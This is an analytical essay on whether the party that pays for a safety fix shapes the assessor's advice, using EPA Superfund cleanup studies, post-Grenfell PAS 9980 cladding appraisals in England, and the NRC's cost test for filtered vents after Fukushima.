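Polluters did the cleanup in the second and third rows, but treatment was much more common when EPA had run the study. EPA ran the study in the first two rows, and treatment was common whoever did the cleanup. GAO concluded that the differences came mainly from who managed the study. Who pays for the fix may still matter, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason polluters' sites got more containment.

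The second row also helps with the argument about working factories, because polluters who could afford these cleanups presumably ran some working factories too, yet EPA's studies still led to treatment. Treatment was common in this row even though polluters may tend to refuse expensive plans, which would leave less treatment in the plans they agree to carry out than in the rest.

This is still a weaker test than an experiment. Nobody assigned the studies at random, and the missing fourth row would have covered sites where a polluter controlled the study but the government did the cleanup. Doing the cleanup is also an imperfect measure of paying for it, because EPA can do the work first and recover the cost from polluters later. The comparison also can't separate the effect of controlling a study from the effect of commissioning it. A polluter who ran a study both chose and supervised the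 contractor, so the contractor may have had the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat did.

GAO's categories could also hide the effect of payment. The Virginia plan used flushing and bacteria, so it doesn't count as containment alone, even though EPA may have chosen a cheaper treatment to reach a settlement. A payer who gets the government to switch from incineration to bacteria saves a lot of money without changing GAO's percentages. The stage comparison is good evidence that control of the study affects the choice between treating and containing waste, but it provides little evidence about which treatment EPA chooses or how clean the soil has to be.

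### An economic study that found no effect

Gupta and colleagues seem to contradict GAO. They studied 127 cleanup plans at 32 wood-preserving sites and 78 sites with soil contaminated by PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. At the PCB sites, the choice of remedy did not depend significantly on whether EPA or the polluter had run the site study. At the wood-preserving sites, EPA's choices varied little with site characteristics, though the sample was too small to detect modest differences.

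Their method explains much of the apparent conflict. They assume that EPA gives each remedy on the list a score, V, which depends on its type and cost. In its simplest form, the score is

V = d + bC,

where C is the cost, b is a negative number that measures EPA's dislike of cost, and d is the value EPA places on that type of remedy, including its permanence. EPA is most likely to choose the remedy with the highest score, but influences the researchers can't observe may lead it to choose another. In this model, the probability of choosing remedy i is

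exp(Vᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(V) for every remedy on the list.

Suppose a list contains a cap with a score of 0 and two treatments that each score 1. The probability that EPA chooses the cap is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.72 + 2.72), or about 16%. If the polluter's contractor leaves out one of the treatments, the probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 2.72), or about 27%. EPA's preferences haven't changed, so a researcher who takes the lists as given would correctly find that EPA treats both sites alike, even though the polluter has made containment more likely at one of them.

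Gupta and colleagues mention the common suspicion that whoever runs the study influences the list of cleanup options. They still take the options and their costs as given because independent contractors work them out from engineering calculations. But when a polluter runs the study, the polluter hires the contractor. An inflated cost estimate for incineration would have the same effect as leaving it off the list.

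The model leaves out a second way polluters could influence a cleanup. EPA first decides how much soil needs attention and then which technology to use, and Gupta and colleagues examine only the choice of technology. A polluter who obtained a looser limit, as at the Florida site, could save money before EPA chose the technology.

Gupta's sample also focused on wood-preserving and PCB sites, where GAO saw little difference. GAO picked wood-preserving sites for its case studies because they all used some treatment, whether EPA or polluters did the work. Of the four most common site types, PCB sites had the smallest gap between polluter-run and EPA-run studies. The large gaps were at industrial and municipal landfills and at sites contaminated with both metals and organic chemicals.

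So the two results can both be right. EPA may weigh cost and permanence in the same way at every site and still choose containment more often when a polluter has drawn up the list of options. This is an inference, since neither GAO nor Gupta and colleagues compared the lists. A better test would have two teams study the same site separately, much as different assessors later examined the same English block of flats and reached different conclusions.

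### Whether the cheaper remedies were too weak

A gap between polluters' studies and EPA's doesn't show which side was right. GAO warned that containment might protect people less well in the long run, but it didn't measure harm at the sites. The polluters' claim that EPA went too far has some support. Gupta and colleagues point out that EPA's risk estimates combined many worst-case assumptions. If an assessor adds up the worst plausible risk from each chemical at a site, as EPA's guidance required, the calculated probability of cancer can exceed 100%.

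Gupta and colleagues also estimate how much extra EPA was willing to spend on permanence. At PCB sites with 10,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil, it would pay about $12 million more to treat the waste on the site than to contain it. At sites with at least 15,000 cubic yards, it would pay about $36 million more. EPA was less likely to choose a remedy the more it cost, but it was still willing to spend a great deal, including polluters' money.

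A $400,000 cap that needs replacing every 15 years is cheaper in the long run than a single $5 million incineration, unless one discounts future costs at less than about 0.5% a year, which is an extremely low rate. This comparison assumes that both protect people equally well, which Gupta and colleagues doubt. If chemicals reach the groundwater before anyone replaces the cap, a new cap won't remove them.

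Some of EPA's treatment plans may therefore have called for more than the sites needed, and some of the polluters' containment plans may have been adequate. The evidence that who controls the study affects the remedy is stronger than the evidence about which remedy the sites needed.

### The ban on polluters' risk assessments

EPA's 1990 analysis found no improper influence but recommended safeguards against it. It proposed that the agency stop polluters from preparing risk assessments (the part of the study that estimates how dangerous a site is), supervise polluters' studies more closely, and have its headquarters review every plan that relied only on containment.

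The assumptions in a risk assessment can greatly change a cleanup goal. GAO describes two former wood-preserving sites on opposite sides of Cavalcade Street in Houston. EPA ran the study of the northern site and set a goal of 1 part per million for a group of cancer-causing chemicals in the soil. Polluters ran the study of the southern site, where EPA approved a goal of 700 parts per million. Officials explained that people might later live on the northern site, while the southern one would probably remain industrial. They also said a separate rule against chemicals leaching into groundwater would lower the southern goal to about 150.

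Such a difference could also have causes other than who pays. At a site in Texarkana, Texas, where people had built homes on contaminated land, EPA tightened the cleanup goal for the same chemicals from 100 parts per million to 0.33 after new guidance assumed that residents would touch the soil more often. When the government decided to buy out the homes, EPA proposed returning to 100. Whoever writes the risk assessment can influence assumptions like these without falsifying any measurements.

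EPA announced the ban in June 1990, saying it wanted more consistent risk assessments. In August it issued *Performance of risk assessments in remedial investigation/feasibility studies*, a directive under which EPA or a state would prepare the risk assessment in all new agreements with polluters. Polluters whose existing agreements gave them this task could finish it under strict supervision.

The ban was much narrower than the Office of Technology Assessment's proposal. It stopped polluters from making the finding about risk but let them keep running the feasibility study, which produces the list of cleanup options. If polluters were influencing remedies by choosing and costing the options, the ban would have done little to stop them. It also can't explain much of the equal rates of treatment that EPA reported for 1991, because many of those plans must have relied on studies that began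 before the ban. The headquarters review of containment plans could have had a quicker effect.

Industry groups challenged the ban. GAO reports that EPA settled with them in December 1991 and agreed to review its decision and ask for public comment. EPA announced a further change in September 1993 in its *New policy on performance of risk assessments during remedial investigation feasibility studies*. A revised policy on 26 January 1996 then replaced EPA's *Guidance* (1991), which had explained how to apply the ban, and polluters could again prepare risk assessments under EPA's supervision. The legal challenge came from companies that expected to pay for the cleanups, but that doesn't make their objection wrong. EPA had defended the ban on grounds of consistency, which it could also pursue by giving everyone the same assumptions to use.

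### The states as a second payer

When the public fund pays for a cleanup, the state usually pays 10% of the construction cost and most of the later upkeep. This gives the state different interests from EPA. Suppose a cap costs $4 million to build and $100,000 a year to maintain for 30 years, while incineration costs $20 million and needs no upkeep. If the state pays for all the upkeep, and future costs count the same as present ones, the bills are as follows:

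| Remedy | Fund pays | State pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | $3.6 million | $3.4 million | $7 million |
| Incineration | $18 million | $2 million | $20 million |

The state saves $1.4 million if EPA chooses incineration over the cap, although incineration costs almost three times as much in total. A state short of money this year might still prefer the cap, because it would pay $400,000 now rather than $2 million. A treatment that needs decades of pumping and filtering would change these figures again. Calling either government "the payer" is therefore too simple when one builds the remedy and the other maintains it.

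States also have considerable power, although they pay only a tenth of the construction cost. J. Winston Porter, then an assistant administrator of EPA, told Congress in 1988 that a fund-financed cleanup couldn't go ahead if the state refused to pay its 10%. If the polluters refused as well, nobody would clean up the site. The Office of Technology Assessment cited his testimony as an example of how payment can constrain EPA's choice. A state also avoids paying its share if a polluter agrees to do the work, so it has a reason to support a remedy that the polluter will accept. Neither GAO nor Gupta and colleagues tested whether states' costs affected the plans.

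### Changing the remedy after the decision

A polluter who dislikes a plan can also try to change it later. Critics suspected that EPA privately agreed to weaken plans in return for polluters' promises to do the work. *Transmittal of Final Report on Regional Trends in Remedy Changes* (Breen, 1999) gives the results of an EPA study of this suspicion. The study covered changes made between the start of the programme and July 1998, ranging from significant adjustments to complete replacements of the remedy. Polluter-led cleanups were not significantly more likely to have such changes than fund-led ones, either nationally or in any of EPA's ten regions.

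This is reasonable evidence against widespread secret deals, but the statistical test compared only how often plans changed. The rates could be equal even if polluters' changes made cleanups cheaper and EPA's changes made them stricter. Equal rates also don't rule out influence on the original plan, and a polluter who had already obtained a cheap remedy would have less reason to ask for a change.

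Polluters initiated 46% of the 148 changes to cleanup plans from 1996 and 1997 that EPA examined, while EPA initiated 23%. That 2:1 ratio roughly matches how they divided the cleanup work at the time. EPA had begun encouraging its regional offices to update old plans when new technology or scientific information could provide the same protection for less money. It estimated savings of more than $350 million in the first year and $390 million in the second. A significant change requires a public explanation, and a fundamental one requires a new proposal and public comment. Residents therefore have a record when EPA weakens a remedy, but not when a contractor never lists a remedy as an option.

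### The rules in 2026

Polluters are still liable for cleanups, with a public fund as backup. Under the federal regulations, in a copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026, officials planning work paid for by the fund are supposed to save its money by encouraging private parties to act, and also to consider treatment. EPA therefore still has a reason to seek settlements with polluters, but it is also instructed to consider remedies they may find too expensive.

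In July 2025, EPA still listed the January 1996 policy as the replacement for its earlier guidance. It also continues to publish the 1991 model agreements for studies that polluters conduct. EPA ultimately chooses the remedy, but a polluter who will pay for the cleanup can still hire the contractor that estimates the risk and lists the possible remedies.

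## Flammable cladding on English blocks of flats

English housebuilders are in a similar position to Superfund's polluters. A housebuilder that must pay to repair a dangerous block of flats can also hire the fire engineer who judges whether the block needs repairs. But the block's owner can hire a different engineer, so two assessors sometimes examine the same building for clients with opposite interests, and Superfund's records contain no such pairs.

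The repairs follow the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, in June 2017. Flames spread up its combustible cladding and 72 people died. The government first looked for other tall buildings with the same aluminium composite material (ACM), and its list now has 516. Many more blocks then turned out to have other combustible materials in or on their walls, such as plastic insulation and timber balconies.

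### Who pays for the repairs

People who buy a flat in England usually get a long lease, while a freeholder owns the building. The freeholder must keep the structure safe and can normally charge the cost to the leaseholders. After Grenfell, leaseholders therefore faced large bills for defects they hadn't caused. The Building Safety Act 2022 limits what owners can charge many leaseholders, and most of the cost now falls on housebuilders, the government and building owners.

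In January 2023 the government asked large housebuilders to sign a remediation contract (UK government, *Developer remediation contract*, 2023). Signatories must deal with "life-critical" fire-safety defects in blocks at least 11 metres high that they built or refurbished in England in the 30 years before April 2022. Barratt Redrow, one of the largest signatories, has set aside about £900 million for building safety and is still reviewing 270 buildings, according to Mondaq's *The Week That Was* (2026).

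Public funds pay to fix cladding on many other blocks. The housing ministry's *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026) gives a central estimate of £15.1 billion for repairing external walls. Government programmes would pay £8.9 billion of this, and housebuilders, social landlords and others would pay £6.1 billion. The government hopes to raise £3.4 billion of its share from a levy on new housing.

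The journalist Peter Apps points out in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* (2026) that the funds cover cladding but not other defects, which are often a substantial part of the job. Leaseholders may also still have to pay for "relevant safety measures". LEASE, an advice service for leaseholders, warns in its guide *Developer remediation contract* that the contract doesn't cover the cost of these measures, so leaseholders still need the certificate used for their legal protections.

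At some blocks the housebuilder pays for the work but does not run it. According to MHCLG's *Developer remediation contract resident factsheet*, if a publicly funded project is already far advanced, the building stays in the fund, the owner completes the repairs and the housebuilder reimburses the fund. At earlier stages the housebuilder can ask to take over the building. If the buildings were similar, comparing remedies between the two groups could help separate the effect of paying for the work from the effect of running it.

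### How an engineer appraises a wall

PAS 9980 is the code of practice for judging whether a block's external walls are too dangerous. BSI, the British standards body, published it in January 2022, sponsored by the Home Office and the housing ministry. The assessor, usually a fire engineer, considers how the wall materials behave in a fire, how they are arranged on the façade, the building's height, and whether residents should stay in their flats or leave during a fire.

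Under the first edition of the PAS 9980 code, the assessor rated a wall's risk as low, medium or high, according to Apps's *PAS 9980*, an investigation for the trade magazine Inside Housing earlier in 2026. Low was for walls such as non-combustible masonry, and high was for walls about as dangerous as Grenfell's. Most tall buildings with combustible materials fell in between, so the assessor had to decide whether a medium risk was "tolerable". This meant being confident that people could escape, or that firefighters could rescue them, before they came to harm. The code called the criteria "inevitably subjective".

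That definition doesn't mention money, so on paper cost can't influence the finding. It can influence the recommended remedy, because BSI's *PAS 9980* (2022) calls for measures in proportion to the risk, taking account of "benefit gained, practicality and cost". But a housebuilder who wants to save money gains most from a finding that the risk is tolerable, even if only just, because the cladding can then stay on the wall. If the risk is judged to be just outside the tolerable range, the work may cost millions.

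BSI was also thinking about leaseholders, who had good reason to fear the cost of safety fixes in January 2022. Its press notice, quoted in Inside Housing's *BSI unveils new cladding fire risk guidance to replace Consolidated Advice Note*, described steps to safeguard residents "while seeking not to expose them to undue financial burdens". A year later the government asked housebuilders to pay many of the bills, so the principle of avoiding undue financial burdens, which was meant to protect flat owners, now also saves housebuilders money.

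### From needless work to mild reports

The code was a response to assessments that had recommended too much work. Under government advice issued after Grenfell, almost every tall building needed a professional review unless its façade was entirely non-combustible or its cladding system had passed a large-scale fire test. There weren't enough assessors, and flat sales froze. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) then introduced the EWS1 form to tell lenders whether a wall might need expensive repairs.

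Banks soon began asking for the form for blocks of every height. Liability insurers pushed surveyors to be cautious, and buildings with fairly minor risks needed multimillion-pound work before anyone could get a mortgage on a flat there. Assessors could face a ruinous claim if they passed a wall that later burned, but they didn't have to pay for any unnecessary work they demanded. The field experiments didn't test the effect of liability, but here it seems to have led assessors to recommend too much work, even though leaseholders had good reason to object because they often expected to get the bill.

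The government withdrew its advice on 10 January 2022. It said people had used the advice to justify an "excessively risk-averse approach", as Mondaq's *“PAS The Time” By Reading The Updated PAS 9980 Guidance* (2026) recounts. PAS 9980 replaced the advice, and RICS changed the EWS1 form to follow the new code, according to Inside Housing's *EWS1 forms updated to follow new government cladding advice*.

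Critics now complain of the opposite, that a housebuilder can pay for a report that rates a serious risk as tolerable. Apps describes a large development in north London whose builder signed the contract. Several blocks have expanded polystyrene insulation, which has performed disastrously in official tests, and timber balconies, which spread fire within minutes in government-sponsored tests. In 2023 the consultancy Tri Fire nevertheless judged the risk tolerable at every block, so the insulation and balconies are staying.

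This case is alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether payers influence assessors, because Apps doesn't report who hired Tri Fire. The problem may also have been specific to the firm, since the Institution of Fire Engineers struck off its founder in 2025. However, as of 2025, the new consultants at the development had not overturned the firm's judgement.

### Views from people in the trade

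Apps also interviewed people who commission, write or dispute these reports. Mark London, a construction lawyer at Devonshires, said that different engineers' reports on the same building can differ astonishingly. He was not surprised that reports for the companies that must pay "can be less rigorous" than those for building owners. Anthony Robson, head of fire engineering at the consultancy Frankham, denied that clients influence reports, and said nobody he had worked with would change a report because of who appointed them.

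Benjamin Ralph, head of building safety and fire at the consultancy Hollis, had mostly seen assessors recommend work when in doubt. Dan Hollas of Clarion, a housing association with 87 buildings over 18 metres high, valued the code because it allowed his engineers to find a solution "without doing absolutely everything".

They are all generalising from their own work. A lawyer mainly sees buildings in dispute, and an engineer may not know what a rival was willing to sign. Still, London and Robson could both be right, because a client who can choose between honest engineers doesn't need anyone to change a report.

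Suppose 30% of competent engineers would honestly call a particular wall tolerable and the other 70% would require work. If a housebuilder has two independent appraisals and may use either, it has to do the work only if both engineers require it. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. An owner who wants a thorough repair and has two such appraisals can rely on the stricter one. The chance that at least one engineer requires work is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 91%.

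Housebuilders have some choice of this kind. The UK government's *Guidance for responsible entities developer remediation contract* allows them to use an existing up-to-date appraisal or carry out their own, as long as it follows PAS 9980. In the example, the bias comes from choosing the assessor rather than from the assessor's sympathy for the payer. Similarly, GAO linked the gap at Superfund sites mainly to who managed the study.

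### The housebuilders' own figures

The UK government's *Developer Remediation Contract Data Release* (2026) gives figures that the housebuilders submitted for 30 April 2026. They were directly responsible for 4,569 buildings. They had found that 2,456 needed work and 1,730 didn't, and had yet to decide on 263. For the other 120, the housebuilder had declared that it had no reasonable concerns about fire-safety defects and knew of none that anyone else had raised.

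The proportions vary enormously between companies. The table shows six of the largest.

| Housebuilder | Buildings | Need work | Need no work | Share needing no work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 814 | 82 | 721 | 89% |
| Vistry | 288 | 140 | 148 | 51% |
| Taylor Wimpey | 445 | 242 | 190 | 43% |
| Barratt Redrow | 817 | 522 | 112 | 14% |
| Bellway | 421 | 402 | 19 | 5% |
| Crest Nicholson | 296 | 280 | 12 | 4% |

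Berkeley accounts for 42% of the buildings that housebuilders say need no work. Without Berkeley, the share of buildings in this category falls from 38% to 27%.

Bellway and Berkeley must both pay for their own repairs, so both would save money if their engineers called more walls tolerable. Yet Bellway reports that 95% of its buildings need work, a much larger share than at Berkeley. A general tendency to favour the payer can't explain such a large gap. Berkeley may have chosen more lenient assessors, or it may have built different buildings.

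Differences between the buildings could matter a lot. MHCLG estimates that 26–31% of English residential blocks over 18 metres have or had unsafe cladding, compared with 5–9% of those between 11 and 18 metres. Height alone couldn't explain the gap between Berkeley and Bellway, but materials and age might. A company that built mostly in brick would have fewer dangerous walls than one that used combustible cladding. Combustible plastic and timber also became common in the 2000s and 2010s, while the contract covers buildings from as early as 1992. The government's table doesn't record these differences.

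Housebuilders as a group also don't appear to be finding suspiciously few problems. They report unsafe cladding on 1,833 buildings, about 39% of those under the contract, compared with the ministry's estimate of 8–14% for all English residential blocks over 11 metres. Paying for repairs hasn't stopped them from reporting many defects, but the comparison can't show that their reports are accurate, because the contract covers newer buildings, which are more likely to have cladding.

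### Two assessments of the same building

Comparing two assessments of the same building removes differences in height, age and materials. Disputes already produce such pairs. According to Apps, the owner and the housebuilder usually each appoint their own fire engineers. Both teams apply PAS 9980 but reach different conclusions, and the lawyers then argue for years.

These pairs would be useful but hard to interpret. The owner often wants the building to meet the regulations that applied when it was built, while the housebuilder insists that it only has to remove risks to life. Some of their disagreement is therefore about which standard applies rather than how dangerous the wall is. The owner also has a financial interest in a stricter report. A building can satisfy PAS 9980 and still have combustible walls, and some owners pay insurance premiums up to 400% higher than before, even after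 repairs. A more thorough repair might lower the owner's premiums, and the housebuilder would pay for the work.

If the housebuilder's engineer finds a wall tolerable and the owner's engineer doesn't, the first report may be too mild, the second may be too strict, or both. Researchers could compare both reports with one from a third engineer, randomly assigned and unaware of who will pay. If the housebuilders' engineers call far more walls tolerable than these neutral engineers do, and the owners' engineers agree with the neutral ones, the housebuilders' reports are probably too mild. If instead the owners' engineers call far fewer walls tolerable, and the housebuilders' engineers agree with the neutral ones, that would suggest the owners' reports are too strict. Researchers would also need to choose the buildings at random, because a sample of legal disputes would leave out buildings where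 everybody agrees.

This would still measure the combined effect of paying for repairs and choosing the assessor. To isolate the effect of payment, an independent body would have to hire all the engineers and vary only who they think will pay.

In 2023 an assessor accepted the ACM and plywood on a block in Leyton, east London, because they were only on the upper floors. In 2025 a different engineer disagreed, and Richard Vincent, a leaseholder, lost his chance to sell his flat and move. Apps doesn't report who hired either assessor, so the reversal is evidence that the code leaves room for disagreement rather than of bias.

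### Audits without published results

A minister, Lee Rowley, told Parliament on 22 May 2024 that his department had commissioned 83 independent audits of assessments obtained by housebuilders. These audits could test the housebuilders' reports, but *High Rise Flats* (2024), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers, gives the number of audits and no results.

In January 2025 an MP asked the ministry what share of Tri Fire's assessments under the contract it had audited. The new minister, Alex Norris, didn't give a figure. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tri Fire* (2025), he replied that auditing had begun, and that the ministry would issue more results over the next few months and intended to start publishing data later that year. A housebuilder whose assessment fell short of the contract's standards would have to address the problem.

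The ministry does not appear to have published any audit results by December 2026. Its April 2026 release on housebuilders has no section on audits, and its July 2026 figures for all the cladding programmes don't list audit results among their contents.

Even 83 results could be informative if the ministry had chosen the buildings at random. If 20% of the audited assessments failed, the failure rate among all assessments would probably be between 11% and 29%. But a sample that size would include only about 15 of Berkeley's buildings and 8 of Bellway's, too few to measure either company's failure rate precisely. The audits would also need to include plenty of buildings assessed as needing no work, because an overly mild finding does the most harm there.

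### Peer review when the public pays

Homes England, the government's housing agency, recently introduced peer review for repairs that use public money. Five other firms examine an assessor's recommendation before anyone agrees the work. This makes it harder for an assessor to recommend an unnecessarily expensive repair just because the government will pay, and the reviewers can also object to a repair that is too weak.

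Homes England also arranges appraisals for owners who can't afford one. In a 2023 tender, it planned to assign these cases to two firms in turn, under a "taxi rank" system, and to use separate contracts for auditing. This would stop an owner from choosing a lenient or strict engineer, as random assignment did for factories in Gujarat. A 2026 Homes England tender also requires consultants to declare possible conflicts of interest before each appraisal or audit.

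However, Homes England represents the payer, so its reviewers could become too keen to save public money. Peer review also covers only assessments that recommend work. If the first assessor calls a dangerous wall tolerable, the five firms do not review that judgment because there is no repair to fund.

### Pressure on the authors of the code

Cost might also affect the code itself. While BSI was rewriting PAS 9980, a source familiar with the discussions told Apps that the technical authors were considering how changes would affect public spending and the speed of repairs. The source accused them of "thinking about what the government wants to hear" rather than giving impartial technical advice.

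Apps says David Crowder, a fire engineer who helped write the original code, has a prominent role in the rewrite. Crowder had previously led a project on real fires at the Building Research Establishment (BRE). The Grenfell Inquiry called it "regrettable" that the BRE had decided not to give the government advice it knew would be unwelcome. Crowder told Apps he thinks those issues don't apply to the rewrite, which BSI manages under its own rules for developing standards. BSI said that its technical author is impartial and that a steering group representing a range of interests makes all the decisions.

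The allegation comes from one anonymous person, and Apps doesn't identify any passage that the authors weakened to save money. But the government does have a potential conflict of interest. FIA's *The draft of PAS 9980* (2025), a notice from a fire-industry association, names the Home Office and the housing ministry as sponsors of the rewrite, and the housing ministry also runs programmes that will pay for more than half of the repairs. Insurers have an interest too, since stricter repairs would presumably reduce claims for damaged buildings. The Association of British Insurers said the redraft didn't "go far enough".

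PAS 9980 openly makes cost part of proportionality, so considering it isn't improper in itself. It would be a problem if the authors set the limit of tolerable risk according to what the government could afford and presented it as a purely technical judgement. This would be anticipatory filtering in the code rather than in a single report, and it would be harder to detect because every engineer would apply the same lenient limit and the paired assessments would agree.

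### The new code and the Remediation Bill

BSI published the second edition of PAS 9980 on 14 September 2026, and it took full effect on 30 September. It has four risk levels (high, medium, tolerable and low), so "tolerable" is now a separate rating instead of a judgement within the medium band. This should make it easier to count how often each assessor calls a wall tolerable. The new edition also explains how to decide whether a building needs an appraisal and includes six fictional worked examples, some of which show that hazardous materials can stay on a wall.

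The revision is not meant to materially change how assessors judge risk. It is still meant to prevent unnecessary work that is "disruptive and costly". Its publication doesn't invalidate reports written under the 2022 edition, so housebuilders can presumably keep relying on many of the findings behind the April 2026 figures.

The Building Safety (Remediation of Unsafe Cladding etc) Bill, which the government introduced on 14 October 2026, would give these judgements more weight. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Remediation Bill* (2026), the bill has passed its second reading in the House of Commons, and the committee examining it should report by 8 December. The government expects the bill's enforcement powers to be available around mid-2027.

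The Bill would require owners of blocks at least 11 metres or five storeys high to assess their external walls and carry out the work an assessor recommends. The government expects to make PAS 9980 mandatory through regulations. Fladgate's *The Cladding Bill* (2026) explains that a building would count as properly remediated once the risk is permanently tolerable. An owner who had no reasonable excuse for failing to act could be prosecuted, so an engineer's subjective judgement could determine whether somebody has committed a crime.

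Owners might also become less willing to dispute a mild report. London points out that an owner could still ask a housebuilder for more thorough work, but would have to worry about criminal penalties if the dispute delayed repairs. He thinks PAS 9980 speeds up repairs by limiting what has to be done.

Legal 500's *Unsafe Cladding Remediation* (2026) says that under the Bill, Homes England would receive every appraisal that recommends repairs or interim safety measures, and could also audit a proportion of those that recommend neither. Focusing on recommendations for work makes sense if the main worry is wasting public money, since the government says funding is available for all the repairs the new duty requires. It is less suited to finding dangerous walls that an assessor has called tolerable. Owners may want a tolerable rating even when the government would pay for repairs, because it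 spares them from publishing a repair plan and carrying out the work.

The Bill's duties also exclude buildings under the housebuilder contract, on the grounds that the contract already imposes equivalent obligations. The new audits would apparently not cover those buildings either, so the ministry would have to check their assessments through the contract audits it promised to report on in 2025.

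## The US nuclear regulator's cost test on new safety requirements

PAS 9980 asks English fire engineers to consider cost but leaves them to judge how much it should count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has a formal cost test for its own safety proposals. Its staff act as the assessors and recommend new requirements to a panel of commissioners, who decide. The plant owner pays for the work but doesn't hire the staff or choose which remedies they compare. Because the owner lacks the control that polluters had over many Superfund studies, it is easier to see how the cost of a fix affects the staff's advice.

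### What the backfit rule requires

A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that a new NRC requirement makes necessary after the plant has its permit or licence. Under the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC can normally impose one only if an analysis shows a substantial increase in protection that justifies the cost. eCFR's *Backfitting* lists what the analysis may consider, including the risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, and the cost of installation and lost operating time, but it does not list the owner's ability to pay.

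The test has two main exceptions. It doesn't apply when a plant must change to comply with its licence, existing rules or the owner's written commitments. It also doesn't apply when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, including when the Commission raises that standard. The Commission must then order the change whatever it costs, although cost may influence the choice between several adequate methods. The staff can't use this exception as a fallback for a proposal that fails the cost test, because the Commission must judge adequacy without considering cost.

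No formula defines adequate protection. Mark Satorius, then the NRC's most senior staff official, describes it in *Qualitative Consideration of Factors in the Development of Regulatory Analyses* (2014) as a level that the Commission sets at its discretion. He also points out that no statute requires the backfit rule, which the Commission imposed on itself.

The backfit rule dates from 1970, and the NRC tightened it in 1985. GAO had found that utilities and the NRC disagreed about what counted as a backfit. GAO wanted a clearer definition, and it wanted a designated official to approve each new demand based on a documented analysis.

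### The price of a filter

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 led to the best-documented use of the test. Operators at the plant struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment, the structure around a reactor meant to keep radioactive material inside. In the United States, 31 boiling-water reactors had similar containments, known as Mark I and Mark II. Opening a vent can stop such a containment from bursting, but if the fuel has already melted, it also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would catch most of that material.

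In March 2012 the Commission ordered reliable vents at all 31 reactors. The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, part of staff paper SECY-12-0157 (November 2012), then compared four options: do nothing more, upgrade the vents to work after the fuel has melted, add a filter as well, or set a performance standard and let each owner decide how to meet it. The staff estimated that the upgrade would cost about $2 million per reactor and the filter option about $15 million. They didn't calculate costs and benefits for the performance standard.

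The staff valued the radiation dose that each option would avert with this formula:

value = D × V × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

D is the dose averted per reactor per year, in person-rem (one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). V is the dollar value of averting one person-rem, r is the discount rate, and T is the number of years the reactor will keep running. The last part of the formula converts the yearly benefit into a single present value.

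The staff estimated that a filter would reduce the expected dose to people within 50 miles from 10.2 to 2.0 person-rem a year, so D is 8.2. These figures are small because they multiply the very large dose from an accident by its probability, about 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year. V was $2,000 in 2012, r was 3% and T was 25 years, so the last part of the formula is about 17.6. The benefit is 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6, or roughly $290,000 per reactor.

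The staff added the other losses that each option would avert and compared the total with the costs.

| Thousands of dollars per reactor | Upgraded vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to the public | 150 | 290 |
| Radiation dose to workers | 11 | 19 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 |
| Property and lost power at the plant | 268 | 430 |
| **Total benefit** | **777** | **1,339** |
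| Installation | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Operation | – | 1,100 |
| NRC's own costs | 27 | 27 |
| **Total cost** | **2,027** | **16,127** |
| **Benefit minus cost** | **−1,250** | **−14,788** |

(The staff's table gives the last figure as −14,778, a small addition error.)

Neither option passes on these numbers, because the upgraded vent costs 2.6 times its benefit and the filtered vent costs 12 times its benefit. In the earlier model, an assessor would prefer the upgraded vent to doing nothing only if λ, the weight on the payer's cost, were below 0.38. The filter costs another $14.1 million for $562,000 of extra benefit, so the assessor would prefer the filtered vent to the upgraded one only if λ were below 0.04. With the disproportion factor of 10 from HSE's chemical-plant example, the upgraded vent would pass and the filtered vent would still fail.

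An ordinary update to the dollar value of radiation dose can't reverse the result. The staff were already considering $4,000 per person-rem, which would have added only about $309,000 to the filter's benefit. With everything else unchanged, the value would have to reach about $98,000 per person-rem for the filter to break even.

The assumed chance of an accident matters far more because every benefit in the table rises in proportion to it. The staff's figure implies one such accident among the 31 reactors roughly every 1,600 years. The filter would break even at about one every 130 years. When the staff tried a rate ten times their best estimate, the upgraded vent's benefits exceeded its costs by $5.7 million, but the filter's still fell short by $2.7 million. When they combined that rate with a value of $4,000 per person-rem of radiation avoided, the filter's benefits exceeded its costs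 by $353,000.

### The staff recommended it anyway

The staff recommended the filter. They acknowledged that its calculated benefits didn't exceed its costs, but argued that it was worth the price once the Commission also considered factors they couldn't put in dollars.

The main one was defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several barriers so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. An earlier NRC study of one plant with a Mark I containment had found about a 75% chance that the containment would fail once the fuel was damaged. The staff also cited their uncertainty about how often accidents happen and the difficulty of evacuating people. They noted that most countries with these containments already had filters or planned to require them. An NRC policy from 1985 counted against the filter, because it said that existing plants needed no further measures against severe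 accidents unless significant new information emerged.

The recommendation implied that these unpriced factors were worth at least $14.8 million per reactor, or about $460 million for all 31. The staff never gave such a figure, so their judgement is hard to check. But they recommended the most expensive option they had priced, despite the cost test and a proposal from the plant owners' trade association for a strategy that could rely on existing equipment.

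The commissioners evidently wanted to know how unusual this was. In follow-up instructions, they asked the NRC staff for earlier cases in which qualitative arguments had justified a requirement that, judging by the numbers, might not have been worthwhile.

### The Commission chose the cheaper vent

On 19 March 2013 the Commission approved the upgraded vent without a filter. According to a letter from the NRC (2013), the Commission also told the staff to spend a year preparing the technical basis for a separate rule on filtering. *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, says the commissioners voted 4–1 against ordering filters immediately, with only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, backing the staff's recommendation. Three of the four opponents of an immediate order supported filtering through the slower rulemaking process.

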